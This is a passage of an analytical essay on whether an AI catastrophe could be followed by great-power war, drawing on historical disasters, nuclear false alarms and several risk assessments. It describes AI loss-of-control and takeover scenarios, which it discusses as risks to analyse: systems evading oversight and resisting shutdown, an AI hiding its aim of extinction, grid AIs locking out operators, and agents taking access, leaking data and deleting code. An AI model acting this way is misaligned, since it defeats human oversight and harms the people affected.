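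Some governments have gone to war partly for food. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with plans to seize Ukrainian grain, and many of its leaders remembered the hunger that a British blockade had helped cause during the First World War. But Germany had just conquered much of Europe, and its leaders expected to win within months. A government with hungry soldiers might not be as confident of victory.

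### Disasters in wars already under way

An AI catastrophe during a war between the United States and China could make them fight harder or stop. *Climate change, disasters and armed conflict* summarises a 2023 book by the political scientist Tobias Ide on how disasters changed existing conflicts. He compared 36 disasters that hit conflict zones in 22 countries between 1990 and 2015. Each killed more than 1,000 people, according to the Ethics & International Affairs review *Catastrophes, Confrontations, and Constraints*. The disasters changed the intensity of the fighting in only half of the cases, easing it as often as they worsened it.

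*Rise or Recede?* (Ide, 2023) reported similar results for 21 conflicts after climate-related disasters: 29 percent escalated, 33 percent de-escalated and 38 percent did not change.

The outcome depended largely on whether one side could exploit the damage. After floods in 1998, rebels in the Indian state of Assam recruited people who had lost their livelihoods and blamed the government, and fighting increased. The 2010 floods in Pakistan put a fifth of the country under water. Soldiers could hardly move, both the army and the Taliban had to provide relief, and the Taliban received fewer volunteers and donations, so fighting decreased. Ide also found sympathy and local solidarity after many disasters, but these rarely changed what the armed groups did.

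The same disaster can have opposite results. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 hit two areas with long-running separatist wars. In Aceh, in Indonesia, the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement in August 2005. In Sri Lanka, the government and the rebels quarrelled over relief money, and full-scale war resumed in 2006. In *De-escalation and Diplomacy*, Ide, Hayes and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have focused too much on how disasters worsen conflict and too little on how they ease it.

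Nearly all of these were civil wars in poor countries. Ide found that disasters were very unlikely to start or intensify armed conflict in countries with little poverty and diverse economies. The United States would normally be such a country, but a catastrophe that ruined its economy would remove much of this protection. Of Ide's findings, the one about opportunity probably applies best to great powers. Two governments that had lost their satellites, their ports and a tenth of their soldiers might fight less simply because they were less able to.

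### Posen's argument and COVID-19

In *Do Pandemics Promote Peace?*, Posen (2020) made a similar argument about great powers a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic. He drew on the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars usually begin when both sides are optimistic about winning. He argued that a pandemic makes governments pessimistic, because soldiers and sailors live close together and infect each other, and a shrinking economy leaves less money for weapons. MIT News quotes his conclusion that "the odds of a war between major powers will go down, not up", probably for years afterwards.

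Posen's argument depends on the disease weakening every power about equally. He accepted that a side that suddenly gained a large advantage might raise its demands faster than the other was willing to give way. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect peace after a catastrophe as uneven as the plague in the earlier example.

Even COVID-19 did not hit every economy equally. China's grew by a little over 2 percent in 2020, while America's shrank by about as much. That June, soldiers from China and India, which both have nuclear weapons, fought on their disputed border in the Himalayas, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese were killed. The soldiers used clubs and stones, and still followed earlier agreements not to fire on each other.

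In September 2020, Azerbaijan started a full war between states when it attacked to recover territory that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Gugushvili and Mckee (2021), in *The COVID-19 pandemic and war*, use this war as their main example. The South Caucasus was a pandemic hot spot, and they suggest more generally that COVID-19 could encourage violence by increasing nationalism and xenophobia. But Azerbaijan also had oil money, Turkish support and modern drones, and it won in 44 days. The pandemic did not deter a government that was confident of victory, which fits Blainey's theory better than the idea that pandemics bring peace. Russia, too, apparently expected a quick victory when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, during the pandemic.

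Civil wars followed no single pattern during the Covid-19 pandemic. More than 170 countries endorsed a United Nations appeal for a worldwide ceasefire, according to *When Covid‐19 meets conflict*, but later research seems to point to a rise in conflict. Mehrl and Thurner (2021), in *The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict*, compared weekly battle counts in countries before and after their first reported case, using data up to April 2020. The average effect was close to zero, and the data were compatible with anything from about three fewer battles a week per country to two more. Lockdowns in the Middle East, however, were followed by about 20 extra battles a week per country. *COVID-19 and armed conflict* (2021), another study by Ide, found temporary declines in four of nine conflicts during the first half of 2020. Fighting escalated in the other five. The University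 of Melbourne's *Coronavirus escalated armed conflicts in several war-torn countries* attributes this escalation to armed groups taking advantage of weakened governments or a distracted world.

None of this contradicts Posen's forecast, because no great powers have gone to war with each other since he made it. But such wars were already so rare that the forecast is hard to test. If the chance of one is 1 percent a year, the probability of six years without one was 94 percent. If the pandemic had doubled the risk, that probability would still have been 89 percent.

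COVID-19 was also mild compared with what these scenarios describe. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, or roughly one for every 500 people. *The Song Remains the Same* (2020) argues that economic and medical advances have greatly reduced the effect of pandemics on world politics. A disease designed with AI to defeat vaccines might undo some of that progress.

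States have also fought wars despite illness and poverty. *Will a Global Depression Trigger Another World War?* points out that the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 did not stop the Russian Civil War or the war between Russia and Poland, and that the Great Depression did not keep Japan from invading Manchuria in 1931.

### The Hundred Years' War and the Black Death

The Black Death is a harder test for Posen's argument because it killed a third or more of Europe's people, in both England and France. The two kingdoms had been at war since 1337 over the English king's lands in France and his claim to the French throne. Edward III of England won a major battle at Crécy in 1346 and captured Calais in August 1347.

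The two sides signed a truce that September, before the plague had reached either country, because both were short of money and tired of fighting. It was due to expire the following July. By then, people were dying of plague in both kingdoms, and the kings extended the truce. The plague probably prolonged it, and the kings kept renewing it until 1355.

The peace was never complete. At the end of 1349, the French tried to recapture Calais by bribing an officer of its garrison, and the two sides' allies kept fighting in Brittany. Talks on a permanent peace failed in 1354. The following year, Edward's son, the Black Prince, led a destructive raid across southern France, and in 1356 he captured the French king at Poitiers. Neither country's population had recovered from the plague, and both would keep falling as it returned.

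After the Black Death, Edward III still wanted his lands in France and the French crown, and the French still wanted him out. The plague may also have given nobles another reason to fight, because labourers had become scarce and expensive and many landowners' incomes fell. Some historians think this made plunder and ransoms more attractive to them, though many had profited from war before the plague.

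The plague reduced both kingdoms' capacity to fight. Edward may have had about 30,000 men by the end of the siege of Calais, before the plague, and the Black Prince afterwards won at Poitiers with about 6,000. A siege needs more men than a raid, so the comparison exaggerates the decline, but it was clearly harder to raise taxes and soldiers from a population that had shrunk by a third or more. Since both kingdoms had this problem, each could still fight the other with a smaller army, so the losses could delay the war without ending it.

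Rivals do sometimes try to exploit a disaster, contrary to the pattern Nelson found for the years after 1950, but a disease can also reach the attacker. According to the English chronicler Henry Knighton, the Scots saw the plague in England as God's revenge and gathered an army in the forest of Selkirk to invade. The plague then broke out among them and killed thousands.

A medieval king had to find thousands of healthy men, feed them and ship them across the Channel, which probably gave diplomats years to extend the truce. Launching missiles takes far fewer people, so a similar loss of life would not guarantee a pause between nuclear powers, though fear of retaliation might still deter them.

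### Nuclear-armed states and a suspected culprit

No past disaster has devastated several nuclear-armed states at once. COVID-19 reached all of them but left their governments and armed forces working. The Black Death did far more damage, but it happened centuries before nuclear weapons existed. Neither shows how leaders would behave if they had lost a third of their people and could still destroy a rival within an hour.

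There is also little evidence about disasters that people blame on somebody, unlike earthquakes, which nobody can sensibly blame on a foreign government. Some American and Chinese officials blamed each other's country for COVID-19, and American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory, but neither government treated the pandemic as an attack.

Survivors of disasters have sometimes blamed innocent people. During the Black Death, people in many European towns accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered thousands of them, even though Pope Clement VI pointed out that Jews were dying of the plague too. After an earthquake destroyed much of Tokyo in 1923, soldiers, police and vigilantes killed thousands of Koreans because of false rumours of arson and poisoned wells. Both cases weakly suggest that people angry after a disaster are more likely to attack a vulnerable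 minority living among them than a powerful enemy abroad. An AI catastrophe might be different, because investigators could name a company and the country where it was based.

### Double catastrophe

A catastrophe could also make war more likely by destroying whatever had been preventing it. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described this kind of sequence in *Double Catastrophe* (2013). In their climate engineering example, countries cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic grounds the aircraft, the warming that the particles had prevented comes quickly, and the survivors face a second disaster when they are least able to adapt.

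Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima nuclear plant and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down.

Some safeguards in nuclear command could fail in the same way. Officers could recognise the false alarm of 1979 because their radars and satellites were working. If a winter blackout outlasted the fuel for a radar's generators, officers who saw a missile on one screen might have no second sensor to check. They might also have no line to Moscow or Beijing, and fewer experienced colleagues to ask.

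The effects of these failures multiply. In an invented example, if warning systems produced a serious false alarm once every two years and staff failed to catch one in 1,000, an alarm would go uncaught once every 2,000 years on average. If damaged equipment made false alarms ten times as common and exhausted staff missed one in 50, that would happen once every ten years. Uncaught alarms would be 200 times as frequent, though neither change alone would make them more than 20 times as frequent. An uncaught alarm would not necessarily lead to a launch.

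Some failures would make a launch less likely. In October 2010, an equipment fault at an American air force base in Wyoming disrupted communication with 50 nuclear missiles for about an hour. None launched, because a missile needs a valid order to launch. If a catastrophe left the president out of contact and launch crews sick at home, most of the weapons would not be launched. The danger grows if leaders foresee this and give commanders permission to fire without them, as some teams in the nuclear hacking wargame did.

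Food trade is another safeguard that could fail. It protects countries from bad harvests, because a drought in Egypt rarely coincides with one in Canada. In late 2007 and early 2008, several large rice exporters restricted exports for fear of shortages at home, and the world price roughly tripled within months, even though the harvest was good. After an AI catastrophe, exporters might do the same on a much larger scale, while damaged ports and a lack of diesel and fertiliser stopped much of the remaining trade. A single bad harvest could then cause a famine that trade would normally prevent.

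Even so, hunger would give the great powers only a weak reason to attack each other. The United States and Russia normally export grain, and the American government estimates that China holds about half of the world's stored wheat. The crop disease could eventually exhaust these reserves, but a war would interrupt planting and make the shortage worse. Egypt is more vulnerable because it imports more than half of its wheat and depends on the Nile, where Ethiopia has built a huge dam. If food ran short, Egypt might threaten the dam to secure water for its fields, and great powers could then join the dispute on opposite sides.

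## How risk assessments treat AI catastrophe and war

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* follow one chain of events. A risk assessment instead gathers evidence about a type of harm and evaluates how it could happen, how bad it would be and sometimes how likely it is. Several assessments published since 2025 cover AI catastrophe, and some also cover war.

A measured assessment shows the evidence behind each claim, separates different mechanisms, gives ranges where the evidence does not support a single figure, and states what evidence would change its conclusions. A calm tone is not enough, because if an analyst politely says that AI will not cause a war and gives no reasons, nobody can check the claim. A frightening conclusion does not disqualify an assessment. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 90 percent and names an experiment that could lower that estimate to 20 percent may be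 badly wrong, but other people can run the experiment.

### Who would be left

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has broader backing than the other assessments. Bengio and colleagues wrote it with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts made the final decisions about the report's content.

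For people to lose control of AI, systems would have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously. Reporting the disagreement is more honest than averaging the experts' estimates into one number, but it gives a government little help in deciding how much to spend on preparing.

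IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. War between states is not one of them, so a government that planned from this list could prepare for an engineered virus and a cyberattack without considering whether either might start a war.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the much narrower question of whether AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer describes an analysis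 by his team of three, although The Sociable calls the three resulting scenarios wargames.

The team thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. People are too spread out to target them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Even fires in the most flammable places would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

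Vermeer's team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But the team thinks an AI could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and spread it quickly around the world, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

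They think none of this could happen by accident. The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could create such a system, perhaps without meaning to.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* calls RAND's main conclusion "vastly overconfident" and suggests that an AI could hack banks and hire people for whatever it couldn't do itself. This is a fair objection to any claim that extinction is very hard, because three people failing to think of a method doesn't show that a much cleverer system would fail too. The RAND hypothesis is at least easy to test, since one convincing scenario would refute it. But the word "conclusively" sets a high bar, because an AI could be quite likely to cause extinction without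 anyone being able to prove it in advance.

The RAND team deliberately left out anything short of extinction, including the collapse of society, so its reassuring findings do not cover the disasters that could precede a war. The 800,000 survivors it counts, scattered across the world, might not form a state and could not run one great power, let alone two. For a war to follow, the disaster would have to be closer to the Black Death, leaving governments still able to feed soldiers or at least staff their missile bases.

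War could also help an AI that was trying to cause human extinction. Vermeer's team expects the last stage to be the hardest, because the AI would have to find isolated survivors. If those survivors had missiles and blamed each other for the catastrophe, they might attack each other, leaving fewer for the AI to find.

### What the dollar figures measure

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by Stix and colleagues in November 2025, goes further than most risk assessments in quantifying these disasters. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 were detailed enough to quantify, and one of those was about war.

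The table gives some of their estimates. All are in trillions of dollars.

| Outcome | Estimate | Range | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts in the United States and Europe | 2.26 | 0.82–3.69 | 5–15 percent of electricity demand goes unmet for three months, at $10,000–15,000 per megawatt-hour |
| US–China clash | 5.5 | 1–10 | Average of two estimates for a conflict over Taiwan |
| Paralysed American infrastructure | 13.3 | 1.28–25.4 | Damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country |
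| Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | 14.4 | 13.8–15 | Average of two estimates of what COVID-19 cost |
| Pandemic on the scale of the Black Death | 120 | 100–140 | 25–35 percent of humanity dies, at $50,000 per life |
| Extinction | 543.5 | 487–600 | Average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate based on the value of a life |

The US–China clash comes from a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND. An AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam electronic signals. Nobody dies at first, but China responds quickly, both sides mobilise forces directed by AI, and skirmishes become common. Stix and colleagues matched this scenario to two published estimates of the economic damage from a conflict over Taiwan. The estimates are losses of 1 percent of world output (about $1 trillion) and 10 percent (about $10 trillion), which average $5.5 trillion.

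Both estimates cover only the disruption of trade. As Stix and colleagues acknowledge, they leave out the direct costs of the fighting, so the war figure would be the same whether the fighting killed 100 sailors or ten million people. The $120 trillion figure for a pandemic counts only deaths, at $50,000 per life, a value taken from the judge Richard Posner's 2004 work on catastrophes. The scenario mentions only "a significant number" of deaths, which Stix and colleagues chose to model on the Black Death.

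The figures therefore don't show that the pandemic is about 22 times as bad as the war. At $50,000 per life, 110 million deaths would cost $5.5 trillion, enough to double the war figure. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would cost $200 trillion in lives alone, well above the pandemic figure. American government agencies often value a life at more than $10 million when they write safety rules. Using that value would make the pandemic figure at least 200 times as high but leave the war figure unchanged, because it doesn't count deaths.

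The figure for extinction has a smaller inconsistency. At $50,000 per life, Posner's $600 trillion implies 12 billion deaths, but about eight billion people are alive. The same method gives $400 trillion with the population that Stix and colleagues used for the pandemic.

The ranges also cover less of the uncertainty than they appear to. Where Stix and colleagues had more than one estimate, their graph shows a 50 percent confidence interval. When there are exactly two estimates, the standard formula returns those two numbers as the ends of the interval. So even if the formula's assumptions hold, an interval such as $1–10 trillion should miss the true value half the time.

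Still, they show enough of their working for a reader to find these problems and recalculate. They also say that they do not estimate how likely any scenario is, so a finance ministry would have to add its own probabilities before using the table to choose between pandemic defences and a hotline to Beijing.

The blackout scenario, also by Kalra and Boudreaux, comes closest to a catastrophe followed by war. AI systems meant to balance electricity supply and demand cause longer and longer blackouts, take over power plants and lock out the human operators. China then accuses the United States of unleashing a destabilising AI and threatens to intervene. The $2.26 trillion estimate includes the lost electricity but not the cost of China's threat. If China intervened, adding the $5.5 trillion for a US–China clash would more than triple the total.

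### War as a tool, a result or a cause

These analyses give war different roles. In RAND's study of extinction, an AI would use nuclear war to kill people. In the clash whose cost Stix and colleagues estimated, an AI's mistake causes the war, and the scenario ends there. They suggest that an AI escalating a military conflict until both sides were bombing each other would usually count as a bounded loss of control, because people could eventually contain the damage or at least confine it to one region.

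That seems reasonable for a conventional war, but much less so for a nuclear one. Stix and colleagues give a nuclear winter that ruins farming for years as an example of an existential catastrophe, while Vermeer's team thinks such a winter would probably leave survivors. The two groups partly use different standards. Vermeer's team would count a small and permanently impoverished population as survival, but Stix and colleagues might count it as an existential catastrophe.

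*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by other researchers at RAND, concludes that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war. According to RAND's summary, leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, and nuclear deterrence discourages attacks. Institutions, human oversight and ways of handling a crisis add protection.

All of these restraints appear in the Cold War record, so the conclusion is well supported for a world that is working normally. That record is weaker evidence about a war after an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe could damage several of the restraints at once. Deterrence would probably hold up better than the rest.

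Kempkey and colleagues reverse the usual order by asking whether war makes an AI catastrophe more likely. They study wars that do not begin between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars. They test the assumption that these wars contribute far less to catastrophic risk than great-power wars, against the alternative that the two contributions are within a factor of ten of each other.

They describe three ways such a war might lead to a loss of control:

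- A government under attack might deploy an AI system before anyone had tested it properly.
- A state that had lost many of its officials might let AI systems take over intelligence, coordination and decisions.
- In the confusion of a war, people might not notice that a system was misbehaving, or might be unable to find and stop it.

A government that is losing a civil war and has seen half its officers flee might give an AI system access to its communications, drones and fuel depots because nobody else can coordinate them. If the system has a goal its operators don't know about, this access gives it far more power to pursue that goal. Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and do not quantify it. The scenario also depends on weaker states and armed groups getting AI capable enough to be dangerous.

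Their evidence on terrorism is somewhat better. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and people linked to cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. The rise began before those reports, and so far human skill has spread rather than knowledge of AI. But the example shows how a distant war could eventually help someone carry out an attack that might start a much larger war.

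On great-power war, they add a second formula to the one described at the beginning:

P = E(instability) × R(crisis) × R(crisis to war)

E(instability) measures how far smaller wars disturb relations between great powers in general, and a value of 1 means they have no effect. R(crisis) is the normal rate of crises between great powers, and R(crisis to war) is the share of those crises that end in war. This formula covers wars that never draw in two great powers directly but make them trust each other less. In 2024, 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active, the most in a record that goes back to 1946.

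Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons to think that the Cold War superpowers avoided direct war despite considerable pressure. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week. An older study examined 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally, and in about 41 percent of them the opponent escalated anyway. When the US Air Force hurried to put its first Minuteman missiles on alert in Montana, a single crew was physically able to launch them without permission.

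The paper expresses confidence on the British intelligence services' scale, which ties phrases such as "highly likely" to ranges of probability. As the paper notes, these phrases describe only the direction of an effect, not its size. The increase in the risk of great-power war could therefore be small. The paper also finds little support for the idea that smaller wars matter much less than great-power wars. This conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because judging it requires knowing the size of both risks, and the paper estimates neither. The evidence does support further research, which the paper also recommends.

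Their work is most useful for studying a war after an AI catastrophe if the order is changed once more. A disaster that bankrupted a dozen governments would probably cause more civil wars, and great powers might back opposite sides in some of them. The catastrophe could lead to a great-power war several years later, after people had stopped connecting the two.

### Recovery

None of these studies estimates how long a country would take to rebuild. The closest measure is the "persistence" axis in the graph by Stix and colleagues, but it represents how hard it is to stop the harm from spreading and leaves out repairing the damage already done. They also use the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity, so the graph cannot show a disaster that kills millions in a day and then ends. Because the scale is logarithmic, the US–China clash scores about 86 out of 100 and the larger pandemic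 about 96, despite the enormous difference in their estimated costs.

Brian Jackson of RAND puts far more emphasis on recovery. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he argues that people should expect damaging AI incidents to become a permanent part of life. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow thought that some accidents are inevitable in systems where many parts affect each other in unexpected ways and there is little time or spare capacity to correct a mistake. Power grids already fit that description, and AI agents that act within seconds would make them fit it even better.

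Jackson describes four possible futures between abundance and the end of the world. In the mildest, incidents are small and local, and AI's benefits far outweigh the harm. In the second, the benefits are only slightly greater than the harm, and in the third they are slightly smaller. In the worst, the harm approaches a global catastrophe, as countries repeatedly suffer from incidents that began elsewhere.

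He then shows how a country that came second in the race for advanced AI could end up ahead. He assumes that it handles accidents a little better, which makes its losses 5 percent lower. In an invented example, AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the leader loses 97 to accidents and misuse, for a net gain of 3. The second country loses about 92, so it gains nearly 8. Even if it started ten years later, its total gains would overtake the leader's about six years after it started.

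This is a good argument for resilience, but it also suggests a possible motive for preventive war. A leading country that saw its rival recover faster after every accident would be a declining power, and would expect its decline to continue. Jackson expects countries whose AI harms others to face diplomatic or economic consequences. If the incidents were bad enough and kept coming from the same country, its neighbours might consider stronger measures.

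Scenario writers pay even less attention to rebuilding. In the race ending of *AI 2027* and in Clymer's story, no states survive to rebuild, and Zweibelson's opening story ends before its survivors start rebuilding.

### Government response

In stories, governments usually know that they are in a crisis. The committee in *AI 2027*, for example, debates one clear question and votes. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises held in 2026 in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which officials found it harder to identify the crisis and the decision they faced. In each exercise, based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

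In the exercise, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, another developer let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the government had no company it could pressure.

The officials had not agreed when a wave of cyberattacks became a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing. They could not independently test the model and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company would also have meant admitting that they had backed the wrong one. They disagreed about whether to share what they knew only with close allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

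No foreign state was behind the simulated attack, so the exercises cannot show how these governments would treat a suspected enemy. They do suggest that the first days after a real AI disaster would be confused even if no rival were involved. A government unsure whether it was in a crisis would have little to report over an incident channel, and other governments might find its silence suspicious.

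Stix and colleagues put more weight on what should happen beforehand. They want developers and governments to limit where AI systems operate, what they can access and what they are allowed to do, particularly in armed forces and critical infrastructure. They also want emergency plans that officials can carry out quickly. They think society will very probably face a loss of control at some point once highly capable systems have enough access, because nobody can rule out every malfunction. They do not say when, which makes the claim difficult to test.

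They also point out that an AI built in one country could kill everyone in all the others, so each country has an interest in making sure no other country lets that happen. They mean this as a reason for cooperation, but China could use the same argument to justify an attack on an American data centre.

The table compares the assessments with two of the scenarios.

| Work | Place of war | Recovery | Government response |
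|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Not one of the three categories of risk | Regaining control may be very costly or impossible | Safeguards for AI systems |
| Vermeer, in Scientific American | A way for an AI to kill people | A few thousand survivors could revive the species | Fewer warheads, limits on greenhouse chemicals, better disease surveillance |
| Stix and colleagues | One of 12 costed outcomes, triggered by AI | Covers stopping the harm but not rebuilding | Limits on AI systems' access, and emergency plans |
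| Kempkey and colleagues | A cause of AI catastrophe and of larger wars | War may weaken the institutions that would contain AI | Crisis management, which worked in the Cold War |
| Jackson | Military power is one of five AI races | A source of advantage over rivals | Resilience, from households up to national government |
| *AI 2027* | Something leaders consider out of fear | No survivors in one ending, no catastrophe in the other | A committee decides whether to stop one system |
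| Clymer | Something an AI provokes before it releases a plague | No states survive | Two enemies make peace within days |

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Some researchers doubt that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to organise policy around. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human direction. A laboratory may improve its models within months, but they expect the wider economy to take decades to make full use of them, because organisations have to change how they work and safety rules slow the riskiest uses.

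Narayanan and Kapoor also think that an intelligent AI would not easily become powerful. For an AI to do great harm, somebody usually has to put it in charge of something important. They argue that a company would first have used it for smaller tasks and noticed if it tended to misread instructions in dangerous ways. They prefer defences that work whatever the model does, such as email filters that catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They recommend resilience and warn that concentrating control of powerful AI could create the weaknesses that governments want to avoid. They do not consider estimates of extinction risk a sound basis for policy.

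If they are right, the first condition for a war after an AI catastrophe will probably not be met for a long time. But their essay explicitly excludes military AI because much of it is secret and it needs separate study. Their argument therefore doesn't cover a general who deploys a system early, fearing that the enemy will do so first.

In September 2025, they clarified that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. Later that year, they and several of the writers behind *AI 2027* published a list of points they agreed on. Both groups expect AI to remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI exists. They also agree that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the right goals, and that such systems should not control critical infrastructure for now. They disagree mainly about how soon strong AGI might arrive and how quickly people would come to depend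 on it.

Critics can cite the incidents of 2026 in reply. Nobody had put the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in charge of anything there. An argument about how much power people choose to give AI is less reassuring when an agent takes access for itself. The false report about the Chinese ship also counts against the expectation that high-stakes organisations will adopt AI slowly and carefully.

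Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both incidents ended without serious harm, and that people in ordinary jobs caught the error about the ship. Jackson lists cases in which agents leaked information, deleted a company's code or hacked other agents in the same firm, and most of these also ended without serious harm. He notes that the harm has so far been modest and has fallen mostly on those who caused it.

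A survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which Jackson cites, partly supports both sides. Among companies already using AI, only about a quarter said in 2026 that they used agents at least moderately, which is consistent with slow adoption. But only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents, so many companies are apparently starting to use agents before they have good controls.

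These incidents weaken the claim that testing AI systems in minor roles will reveal dangerous behaviour in time, but they don't refute the broader expectation that damage will stay limited. An AI system that passed all its tests and then blacked out a large region for weeks would be more decisive evidence against that expectation. Several more years of frequent incidents that do little damage, even with far more capable agents in use, would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

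### One risk at a time

There are good reasons to assess risks separately. A virologist can judge the evidence on pathogens without knowing anything about Taiwan, and a reader can see where each estimate comes from. Combinations also quickly become unmanageable. With ten risks, there are 90 ways for one to follow another, and for most of them there would be nothing to study.

Assessments of a single risk tend to assume that everything else is working. RAND's researchers count on leaders, institutions and human oversight to prevent a war, and estimates of the harm from a pandemic assume that nobody bombs the vaccine factories. If a pandemic killed a quarter of humanity, both assumptions would be in doubt. Adding the harm from a pandemic to the harm from a war would leave out the extra deaths caused by the two happening together, and the possibility that the pandemic caused the war.

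A measure that reduces one risk can increase another. Suppose the United States had an emergency plan to disconnect every AI system from its military networks within an hour of a suspected loss of control. This might be an excellent defence against rogue AI, but Chinese officers would see American command systems go offline in the middle of a disaster and might take it for the first step of an attack. If American warning centres relied on AI to interpret radar data, they would also be less able to recognise a false alarm. An exercise that included only the rogue AI would not reveal either problem.

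Planners could find such conflicts without studying all 90 combinations. Kempkey and colleagues look for conditions that recur in many of their causal chains, such as the quality of information, the time leaders have to decide and how threatened great powers feel. Planners could ask how a given catastrophe would affect each of these conditions. For the emergency plan, this would mean having another way to check radar data and telling Beijing in advance what a shutdown would look like.

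## How likely the whole chain is

A government will want some idea of how likely an AI catastrophe followed by a war is before it pays for backup radars or a direct line to Beijing. Nobody can measure this likelihood, and impressions are a poor substitute because people often find an event easier to believe once they have heard how it would happen.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman tested this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their subjects included 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

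An invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break, because the break happens in every case where both happen. But the forecasters who read about the invasion gave a geometric mean of 0.47 percent, while the others gave 0.14 percent. A geometric mean keeps a few very high answers from dominating. A similar question about American oil consumption produced a smaller effect. Forecasters put the chance of a 30 percent fall at 0.22 percent, but at 0.36 percent when the question added a dramatic rise in prices.

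Tversky and Kahneman think people more naturally ask how likely a break in diplomatic relations would be if the Soviet Union had invaded Poland than how likely both events are. The first probability is fairly high, and it raises people's estimate of the second. Someone who reads a scenario in which a plague has killed a fifth of China's people and Beijing blames an American laboratory could likewise overestimate the chance that all of this happens and war follows.

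The experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth. Neither event happened in 1983, but with probabilities this small, that was likely whichever group was right. Perhaps the first group's estimate was too low because few of them had thought of Poland. So a story can make people overestimate a danger, but it can also remind them of a real one.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many errors of this kind disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results support Gigerenzer's argument. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When students were asked how many men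 out of 100 instead, only 25 percent did. The error rate fell to 11 percent when they also had to estimate beforehand how many of the men were over 55.

### The chain with invented numbers

We can apply the same method to the four conditions set out at the beginning by imagining 1,000 ways the rest of this century might go and counting how many meet each condition in turn. The probabilities are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

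| Condition | Probability | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 0.1 | 100 |
| At least two great powers survive and can fight | 0.5 | 50 |
| The catastrophe gives them a serious motive for war | 0.2 | 10 |
| Restraint fails | 0.5 | 5 |

War follows a catastrophe in five futures out of 1,000:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005

Once a catastrophe has happened, its probability is 1 and the chance of war rises to 0.05. An official writing instructions for the week after a catastrophe needs that figure, but a finance ministry deciding today what to spend on prevention needs the smaller probability of the whole chain.

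Doubling any one probability doubles the result to 0.01, but some of the probabilities could be further off than others. The chance that restraint fails can at most double, because doubling it would make failure certain. The chance of a serious motive could be five times as high, which would give 0.025.

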